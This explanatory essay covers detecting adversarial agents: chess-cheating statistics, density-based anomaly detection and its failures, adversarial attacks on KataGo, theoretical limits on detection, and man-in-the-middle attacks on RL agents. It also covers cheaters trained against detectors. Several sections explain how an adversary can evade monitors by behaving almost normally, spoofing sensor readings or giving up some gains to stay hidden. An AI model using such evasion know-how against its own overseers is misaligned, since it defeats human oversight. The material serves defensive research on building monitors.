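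In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2025) describes a two-stage process, screening and a full test, for which he designed the formulas and software. Screening measures how often a player's moves agree with a chess engine's and how much worse the player's other moves are. It converts the result to an index with an expected value of 50 for the player's rating and a standard deviation of 5. In his slides for *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan sets alerts at 65, 70 and 75 but stresses that screening makes no formal judgement.

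FIDE (2022) set a z-score threshold of 5 for games played in person when there is no other evidence. The table adds the probability that a fair player exceeds each level by chance, assuming a normal distribution.

| Standard deviations above expectation | Probability for a fair player | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 161 | May support other evidence |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | Amber alert in screening |
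| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | Orange alert in screening |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | Red alert in screening; sufficient alone in the full test |

The threshold for acting without other evidence is so high because cheating is rare. Suppose that one player in 10,000 cheats. With a threshold of 3, only about 7% of the players above it would be cheaters, even if every cheater scored that high. With a threshold of 5, over 99% would be cheaters, even if half of all cheaters scored below it. For online chess, FIDE explicitly uses the observed rate of cheating and arrives at odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play.

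In his slides for *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*, Regan also argues that a z-score of 3.10 does not by itself show guilt, because about one fair player in 1,000 would score that high. In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, he suggests that a threshold of 4.75 or 4.5 might be enough for a case without other evidence, though 4.5 would produce about 12 times as many false positives as 5.

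The number of fair players flagged also depends on the number of tests. In *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, Silver quotes Regan as saying that a million online games a day is the norm. If officials tested each game once with a threshold of 5, some fair player would exceed it about once every three and a half days.

An accuser who ignores how many chances an unlikely result had to occur can mistake honest play for cheating. In November 2023, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, questioned a run of 46 online games in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top five players, had scored 45.5 points. Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked those games from more than 3,500. Suppose an honest player as strong as Nakamura has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a run in any given block of 46 games. The full record contains 76 separate blocks, so the chance of at least one such run is about 7%,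 or more if we count runs that span two blocks.

In *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024), Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov estimated a 99.6% probability that Nakamura had not cheated. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the chess site's investigators produced nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating. The 2026 paper proposes a monitor that examines the order of a player's results and limits the probability of ever accusing an honest player, however many games it checks. Gauthier and colleagues' test for repeated games has the same kind of guarantee.

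Chess officials also have the advantage of knowing what this kind of cheating looks like. An engine's help makes a player's moves resemble the engine's, so the test can ignore other oddities. TIME reports that when Magnus Carlsen suspected Hans Niemann of cheating, Regan found that Niemann had played more aggressively than his rivals but within the expected range for his rating. The Go adversary would easily pass this type of test because it plays far worse than an engine.

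### Why the densest point is almost never observed

Density can mislead even when the reference population is right. Take 128 activations that are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1. At a distance r from the origin, the log-density is

log p(x) = −64 log(2π) − r²/2

so the densest point is the origin, where every activation has its average value. But r² is a sum of 128 squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. It therefore has mean 128 and standard deviation √256 = 16, and nearly all observations lie about 11.3 from the origin. The origin is e⁶⁴ times as dense as a typical observation, which is about 6 × 10²⁷, yet the chance that r² is even below 64 is less than one in two million.

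The explanation is that there is very little space near the origin. The amount of space at distance r grows in proportion to r¹²⁷, so the probability of being at that distance is proportional to

r¹²⁷ e^(−r²/2)

which is largest at r = √127, or about 11.3. A detector that raises an alarm only when density is low would give its best score to an opponent that somehow kept every activation at its average, although this essentially never happens in normal play. The two-sided test for teammates covers this case by treating scores that are too high as suspicious too.

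Large neural networks that model images show a similar failure. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as frogs, horses and trucks. They then tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The negative log-likelihood, where a lower value means a higher density, averaged 3.464 bits per dimension for the new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for the house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

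The same thing happened with two other kinds of model and with several other pairs of image collections. But a model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers explained the difference using the averages and variances of the two collections and the shape of the fitted density. In the Gaussian example, suppose an odd opponent causes the same average activations as usual but only half the spread. The average of r² falls from 128 to 32 and the average log-density rises by 48, so the opponent looks more normal than any of the players in the reference population.

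Researchers still disagree about the cause in real models. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists three explanations: regions of high density contain little probability, the models are inaccurate, and simple features shared by many images dominate the likelihood. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the odd ones, and that partly trained models often detect odd images better than fully trained ones. If this carries over to games, a model fitted to complicated play might score simple, repetitive play as very normal.

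It's unclear how often this happens with the data a defender collects. The title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) suggests the effect is rare in tables of separate measurements, and a record of joint positions and forces is more like such a table than an image. In the robot contests, the adversary did cause the least likely activations. A designer should test for the effect but need not assume it.

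### How the choice of coordinates changes the verdict

A better model would not solve every problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the ranking of observations by density depends on how the designer chooses to record them. If z is another way of recording x, and neither loses any information, then in one dimension

density of z = density of x / |dz/dx|

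Suppose the distance x between two robots is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If the designer records x² instead, the robots' behaviour doesn't change, but the density is 50 when x = 0.01 and 0.5 when x = 1, so close contact looks very normal. If the designer records √x, the same behaviour has densities of 0.2 and 2 at those distances, so close contact looks abnormal.

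Changing the units or rotating the axes multiplies every density by the same factor, so it leaves the ranking of observations by density unchanged. Nonlinear transformations, such as squaring or passing data through a layer of a neural network, can change it. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, changing the coordinates can produce almost any ranking, and that one choice of coordinates makes every observation equally dense. They argue that a good detector with unlimited data should give the same result in any coordinates, and that detectors based on density alone do not.

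Their proof covers continuous data, but they note that categories cause a similar problem. In the three-action example, an advance has probability 0.7 and a retreat 0.1. If the designer distinguishes eight equally common directions of advance, each has probability 0.0875, so any advance now looks less normal than a retreat. The designer therefore needs a reason for choosing particular measurements, such as knowing which differences between players matter.

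### Typicality tests and likelihood ratios

One response to these problems is to test whether an observation's density is typical, not whether it is high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take a batch of M observations and raise an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. They set ε by drawing many batches from normal data that they kept out of training, so the test needs no examples of anomalies.

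The test often needs several observations to work. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, with a false positive rate of about 1%. With a model trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it flagged only 20% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 images and 74% of batches of 25. In other cases, the likelihoods of normal and odd images overlapped so closely that larger batches did not help. A defender may have to count a whole episode as one independent observation, and ten episodes is a long time to play against an adversary.

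An observation can also have a typical density even though one of its values is extreme. In the Gaussian example, suppose that one activation is 11.3 standard deviations from its mean and the other 127 are at their means. Then r² is about 128, so the observation passes the test, though a separate check of that one activation would reject it. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises typicality tests and several related methods for reducing everything in the model to one or a few numbers.

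Another response is to compare two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that an image's likelihood depended heavily on how much of it was empty background. They trained a second model on normal images with random changes, which destroyed the objects but preserved the general statistics of the background. Their score is

log (p(x) / p₀(x))

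where p is the original model and p₀ the background model. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

For a model of clothing pictures tested on handwritten digits, this raised the AUC from 0.089 to 0.994. The improvement was much smaller for DNA from bacteria discovered after those in the training data, where the AUC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The unfamiliar bacteria were often close relatives of familiar ones, and the method worked better on more distant species. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of random change on a separate set of odd inputs, but one can use simulated inputs if no real ones are available.

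Forced moves that everyone plays would be a kind of background in a game, and a likelihood ratio could remove their effect. But the ratio still measures whether play has the distinctive patterns of the reference population, which a beginner's play lacks as much as an adversary's does.

### Comparing the record with a model of adversaries

The defender can separate hostile play from odd play by including both in the comparison. Suppose that 10% of opponents are beginners who advance, hold and retreat with equal probability, and 0.1% are adversaries who do so with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rest are ordinary players, whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sequence retreat, hold, retreat, advance, retreat gives these results.

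| Opponent | Share before play | Probability of the run | Share after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.00014 | 23% |
| Beginner | 10% | 0.0041 | 76% |
| Adversary | 0.1% | 0.0065 | 1.2% |

An adversary is 46 times as likely as an ordinary opponent to produce the run, but only 1.6 times as likely as a beginner. The defender should therefore conclude that it is probably facing a beginner. If the opponent really is an adversary of this type, the odds of an adversary against a beginner will take roughly 40 moves on average to reach 20 to 1.

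The drawback of this approach is that the defender must specify how adversaries behave. Le Lan and Dinh cite a result that no test can beat chance at separating normal data from a completely unspecified alternative. If the defender specifies the wrong behavior, hostile play can make an opponent look less hostile. In the example, a new adversary that won by holding on every move would look slightly less hostile after each one, because the known adversary holds less often than a beginner does.

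Later work on Go shows how quickly a new attack can appear. KataGo's developer added positions from the loop attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. They also found a different attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move.

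The researchers next alternated between training the defender and training the adversary for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The new adversary still used a loop, but of a different shape.

These experiments tested only defences, but a detector trained on recorded attacks would also have to generalise to new ones. A hand-written rule that detects surrounded loops might recognise the variants better than a neural network does, since people find all of them easy to understand. It would miss the attack that gives away two stones, which needs no loop. It would also flag harmless games in which a loop formed. If the rule flagged 1% of harmless games and every loop attack, and one game in 1,000 contained such an attack, about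 9% of alarms would be correct.

### Checking whether the defender is losing value

A defender that doesn't know how adversaries behave can watch for the harm they cause. It can track its expected result and raise an alarm if this falls without an obvious reason. A beginner's strange moves usually improve the defender's expected result, so they would not trigger the alarm.

This method relies on the defender's ability to judge its own position, which may be what the adversary exploits. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured its loop of stones. In a sample of 25 games, KataGo's last opportunity to avoid defeat came about six moves before the capture on average, so an alarm based on the estimate would usually have come too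 late.

A second evaluation with more search could give earlier warning. Researchers tested KataGo on ten positions where, with 1,600 visits, it had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But this takes about 300 times as much computation, and an adversary trained against a defender that searches more can set deeper traps. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

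The defender can also compare an opponent's results against different players. The Go adversary loses to amateurs but beats a program that beats professionals, which would be very unusual for an honest player. This comparison needs a record of the opponent's other games, so it fails if an attacker can easily open new accounts. The program's defeat alone is weaker evidence, because an honest opponent may be stronger or luckier. The expert who copied the attack would also be hard to identify this way, since he could beat most amateurs anyway.

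### Probing moves and cheap responses

A defender can probe an opponent by making a move that adversaries and harmless players are likely to answer differently. In the Go example, it could leave a loop slightly exposed and see whether the opponent starts to surround it. Suppose that an adversary would do so 90% of the time and a beginner 30% of the time. Each such response triples the odds that the opponent is an adversary, so starting from one in 1,000, it would take seven in a row to make an adversary more likely than not. Each probe may weaken the defender's position or, as in the repeated games, end cooperation for good, and a short game may not leave time for seven probes.

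The defender may not need to be sure of an attack if a mistaken response would do little harm. The same calculation applies to the runner that blinds itself, which should heed an alarm only if the alarm has at least a 27% chance of being correct. Where only 8.7% of alarms are correct, a response is still worthwhile if the defender loses less than about 9.5% as much by responding to a harmless player as it gains by responding to a real attack. Excluding a player would rarely meet this condition, but a closer look often would. Chess officials can respond to a screening alert by watching the player more carefully, which does an honest player little harm. Accusations are more damaging, and FIDE treats reckless or manifestly unfounded ones as a violation of its rules.

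In Go, a defender that is far ahead could respond by playing a few safe moves around its large groups. An early version of KataGo made such moves unnecessarily, and it became harder to beat as the adversary's training went on. Wang and colleagues think these moves often happened to save groups that KataGo had not recognised were in danger. The moves give up points, so they are low-risk only for a player with a large lead.

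Some protections weaken play so little that they can be used in every game, without a detector. Before finding the loop attack, the researchers trained an adversary that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this protected version, which still won about 46% of games against the unprotected one. But a new adversary trained against the protected version learned the loop attack and won all 1,048 test games in which KataGo did not search.

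## Adversaries that behave almost normally

An adversary can play so much like an ordinary agent that the record contains little evidence against it. This limits how well any detector can perform, even one with a better model or statistic.

### The most that any test can detect

Let P be the probability distribution of the defender's records when the other agent is normal, and Q the distribution when it is an adversary. Any test comes down to a set A of records that trigger an alarm. Its false positive rate is P(A) and its true positive rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set:

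TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

Therefore, for every test,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The limit also applies to tests that check the record after every step, since they too flag some complete records and pass others. For one move in the three-action example, the distance between an ordinary opponent and an adversary who picks each move equally often is 0.37. An alarm on any hold or retreat reaches this limit, with a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 30%.

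The distance is hard to calculate for long records. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier because it adds up over the steps, and Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on the distance:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

KL is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Suppose the adversary's behaviour diverges from normal by 0.001 nats per step, roughly the difference between choosing two actions 50:50 and choosing them 52.2:47.8. The table gives the highest true positive rate that Pinsker's inequality allows at a 1% false positive rate. The last column gives the rate for the best possible test in the 52.2:47.8 example.

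| Steps | Total divergence | Limit on TV | Limit on true positive rate | Best test in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 12.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.224 | 23.4% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.707 | 71.7% | 18% |

The limits hold for any behaviour with this divergence, so a particular adversary may be much harder to detect than they suggest. In the example, even a test designed for this adversary needs about 7,900 steps to catch it 95% of the time, while an episode of Tag, the chase game in the teammate studies, lasts 25 steps. Halving the bias would cut the divergence per step to a quarter, so the test would need four times as many steps.

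### How much harm a small deviation can do

A similar argument limits the damage. Let P and Q now be the distributions of the full trajectory, which includes everything that affects the defender's return. Suppose the return R always lies between a and a + B. The expected loss is the sum over all trajectories τ of

(R(τ) − a) × (P(τ) − Q(τ))

Subtracting a makes no difference, because P and Q both sum to 1. Trajectories that are more likely under attack can only reduce the sum. For the others, R(τ) − a is at most B, and the differences P(τ) − Q(τ) add up to the total variation distance. Therefore

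expected loss ≤ B × TV(P, Q)

At 0.001 nats per step, an adversary can lower the defender's win rate by at most 11.2 percentage points in a game of 25 steps. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 70.7 points, which offers little protection.

The inequality also shows that an attack with a large effect must leave evidence somewhere in the full trajectory. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of episodes and the normal one 47%, so the two trajectory distributions are at least 0.39 apart. A test that flags every episode the runner loses has true and false positive rates that differ by exactly 0.39. But its false positive rate is 47%, and it can't flag an episode until the game is over.

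Rare disasters are a more serious problem because they make B very large. Suppose an accident is 1,000 times as bad as losing an ordinary game, and an adversary raises the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. This adds as much expected loss per episode as losing one ordinary game. But if nothing else changes, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 1.1% of attacked episodes.

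### What a partial view leaves out

A detector uses only the part of the trajectory that it records, even though harm depends on the full trajectory. Discarding information can't increase the total variation distance between normal and adversarial behavior, and can reduce it to zero.

Suppose a teammate must open the left or right gate to match a signal that the defender can't see, and the two signals are equally likely. A compromised teammate always opens the wrong gate, but it still opens each gate half the time and in random order. A detector that records only which gate opens can't distinguish the two teammates. If it also records whether the correct gate opened, it can tell them apart after one observation.

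Averaging a long record into one number also discards information. Such losses help explain how real detectors can miss serious attacks, as in the foraging game.

### False feedback from a man in the middle

Sometimes the adversary controls what the defender observes. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti (2026) study an agent that operates a machine over a network. The adversary replaces the sensor readings with false ones that suggest normal operation, while it steers the machine towards failure. If the false readings respond to the agent's commands exactly as real ones would, no test of those commands and readings can detect the attack. One known countermeasure is to add a secret random signal to the commands and check that the readings respond to it.

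In this study, the adversary has to learn the machine's behaviour by eavesdropping, so its false readings contain errors. The defender has no model of the machine either. It has learned an estimate Q̂(x, u) of the total future reward from taking action u in state x, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. If the estimate is accurate, it should on average equal the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The detector therefore calculates

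d = Q̂(x, u) − r − γV̂(x′)

where r is the reward, x′ the reported next state and V̂(x′) its estimated value. It averages d separately for each combination of state and action.

If Q̂ is never wrong by more than ε, these averages settle within (1 + γ)ε of zero in normal operation, so the detector raises an alarm when one goes beyond that. The adversary's errors shift each average by an amount that depends on how they change the expected reward and the value of the next state. Let Φ be the smallest such shift. The "information advantage condition" is

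Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

The factor of 2 accounts for the defender's own errors, which may partly cancel the shift. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the alarm threshold is 0.14 and Φ must exceed 0.28. When the condition holds, the probability of detecting an attack without false alarms approaches 1 as the record grows. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarm comes before the machine fails.

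If the condition fails, detection is no longer guaranteed but may still be possible. Rani and Franceschetti call the condition necessary and sufficient, but only for their own algorithm and a defender that may follow any policy. Such a defender might visit only the state where the adversary's errors matter least. A defender that visits other states may still raise a correct alarm.

A different detector might also use evidence that this one ignores. In the simulation, an agent walks along a line of 11 positions, and positions at equal distances from the centre have equal value. Suppose the agent tries to stay at the centre, and the false readings show it drifting only to the left instead of equally to both sides. The average of d would not change, but counting the moves in each direction would reveal the attack.

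An adversary that attacks only a fraction ν of the time shifts the averages less, and the condition becomes νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε. If it attacks half the time in the numerical example, Φ must exceed 0.56. A defender can compensate by learning more accurate values.

This leads to a comparison of learning times. The adversary's errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of its observation time, and the defender's errors shrink at the same rate with its training time. The defender's training time must therefore grow in proportion to the adversary's observation time, multiplied by

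(1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

This factor is about 9 at γ = 0.4 but 3,610 at γ = 0.9, so a defender that plans far ahead needs much more training. In 1,000 simulated trials for each pair of learning times, a roughly straight line separated the pairs with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

Rani and Franceschetti also claim that no detector can do better than linear growth. Their proof assumes that reliable detection requires the information advantage condition, but they established this only for their own algorithm. It therefore remains open whether another kind of detector could work with less training.

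### When the detector and the adversary both adapt

According to the theory, an adversary can avoid detection by giving up some of its gains. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, measured this trade-off for cheats that reveal hidden information, such as opponents behind walls. They used two simple games. In one, a player collects items on a grid and normally sees only the nearest squares. The other is blackjack, in which the cheater sees the dealer's hidden card and the deck. They trained a cheater and a detector in turn, and varied how strongly they penalised the cheater for arousing suspicion.

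As the penalty increased, the detector's AUC and the cheater's reward fell together, so detection reduced the harm even when it seldom identified the cheater. At an AUC of 0.6, the cheater kept about 30% to 40% of the advantage that an unrestricted cheater had over an honest player. In blackjack, an honest player averaged −0.03 per game and an unrestricted cheater 0.70, so this cheater would earn roughly 0.19 to 0.26.

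If the ROC curve has its usual concave shape, an AUC of 0.6 means that the true positive rate is never more than 20 percentage points above the false positive rate. That gap is far too small to judge a player from one game. Park and colleagues suggest using behaviour over several games. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread and the games were independent, summing the scores from about 120 games would catch 95% of these cheaters at a false positive rate of 1%. A cheater trained against the combined score might behave differently, but it would probably have to give up more of its advantage.

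At the same level of detectability, a cheater earned more against a fixed detector than against an updated one. The updated detector worked best when it used the whole trajectory, while for the fixed detector it hardly mattered whether it used the whole trajectory, only its length or only the reward. When the cheater had little reason to hide, training against it improved the detector, probably because the cheater tried many styles of play as it learned.

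The simulation favours the cheater because the cheater learns the exact probability of cheating that the detector assigns to each game. Real cheaters usually learn only whether they have been banned. The study also includes only one honest policy, so it doesn't test how the detector treats honest players with unusual styles.

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tried a similar approach on records of state-backed influence campaigns on Twitter. Their detector reads an account's posts one at a time and decides whether to wait, flag the account or pass it. They trained simulated accounts and detectors against each other in ten separate games, ranked the simulated accounts by how often detectors missed them, and trained a final detector on them from easiest to hardest to detect.

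A detector trained only on 12 archived campaigns missed 43% of the adaptive accounts and wrongly flagged 12% of real accounts outside any campaign. The final detector missed 15% and wrongly flagged 10%. The adaptive accounts were new runs of the same policies the final detector had trained on, so the result shows that it learned to recognise known adversaries.

Tian and Rizoiu tested each detector by freezing it and training new adversaries against it for 100 rounds. In the worst case, the final detector missed 23%, compared with 81% for the detector trained only on archives. A detector trained against the same adaptive accounts in random order missed 37%, so the order of training also mattered. Every detector faced the same limited attack, and a longer attack might succeed more often. In Go, newly trained adversaries still beat a defender after nine rounds of training against earlier adversaries.

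The detector also performed better on real campaigns by states absent from its training data, with an F1 of 0.81 compared with 0.62 for training on archives alone. IOHunter, an existing detector that combines language with links between accounts, reached 0.79, so the advantage over the best alternative was small on these campaigns. A false positive rate of 10% is also too high for automatic bans when campaign accounts are rare.

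Some of these adversaries learned to avoid detection without losing much of their ability to attract reactions. Accounts that learned only to attract reactions became easier to catch, because they adopted the rapid, emotional retweeting common in the archived campaigns. But accounts that first learned to attract reactions and then learned to avoid a detector were still predicted to get about 19 more reactions per post than the campaigns they imitated. A defender therefore can't assume that an adversary is harmless because it has become hard to detect.

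### Planning for the worst without identifying anyone

A team can instead choose plans that work acceptably even if a member sabotages them. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* models a team in which an unknown but fixed group of agents is compromised. At each step, a central controller announces a joint action, and the compromised agents may replace their own parts of it. The controller observes the state and the reward but not the replacements. The security value of a plan is its expected return under the most damaging replacements, much like the security value in repeated games.

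Suppose two agents can carry loads together or separately. Together they deliver 1 unit if both cooperate and nothing if one lets go. Separately they deliver 0.8 if both work and 0.4 if one sabotages its share. If one of them is compromised, working separately has the higher security value, 0.4 instead of 0. But it delivers 0.2 less whenever no sabotage occurs, so it delivers more on average only if sabotage would occur in more than a third of runs.

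The paper's algorithm learns such plans from experience. It considers hypotheses that assign each state an action and a minimum return that the action is supposed to ensure, and it discards those that conflict with what it has observed. Over K runs, the team's expected total reward falls short of K times the best security value by at most an amount that grows roughly as √K. Any average shortfall per run therefore approaches zero as K grows, whatever the compromised agents do, even if they behave well for a long time before they attack.

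The guarantee becomes useful only after a very large number of runs. In the simplest case, with one state, one step and two agents with two actions each, the reward can't fall short by more than 1 per run. With the constants in the theorem, the guarantee improves on this limit only after about 5 million runs. The algorithm may learn faster in practice, but the paper reports no experiments that test this. The paper also assumes a method for solving a difficult optimisation problem before each run, and nobody has shown that a computer can always do this in a reasonable time.

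Even with unlimited runs, the team can't be sure that its current plan is safe, because it learns about a weakness only when someone exploits it. Suppose two plans normally work equally well, and a compromised agent could ruin one of them but never does. The record looks the same whichever plan is vulnerable, so the controller can do no better than guess. The paper proves that in cases like this, any algorithm's total shortfall in security value can be at least K/2, even though the team has not yet lost any reward.

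Keeping the plan secret can raise the security value. Suppose a team must take one of two routes and a compromised member can block one of them. If the member learns the team's route first, it can block that route every time, and the security value is 0. If the member has to choose without knowing the route, the team can pick one at random and get through half the time.
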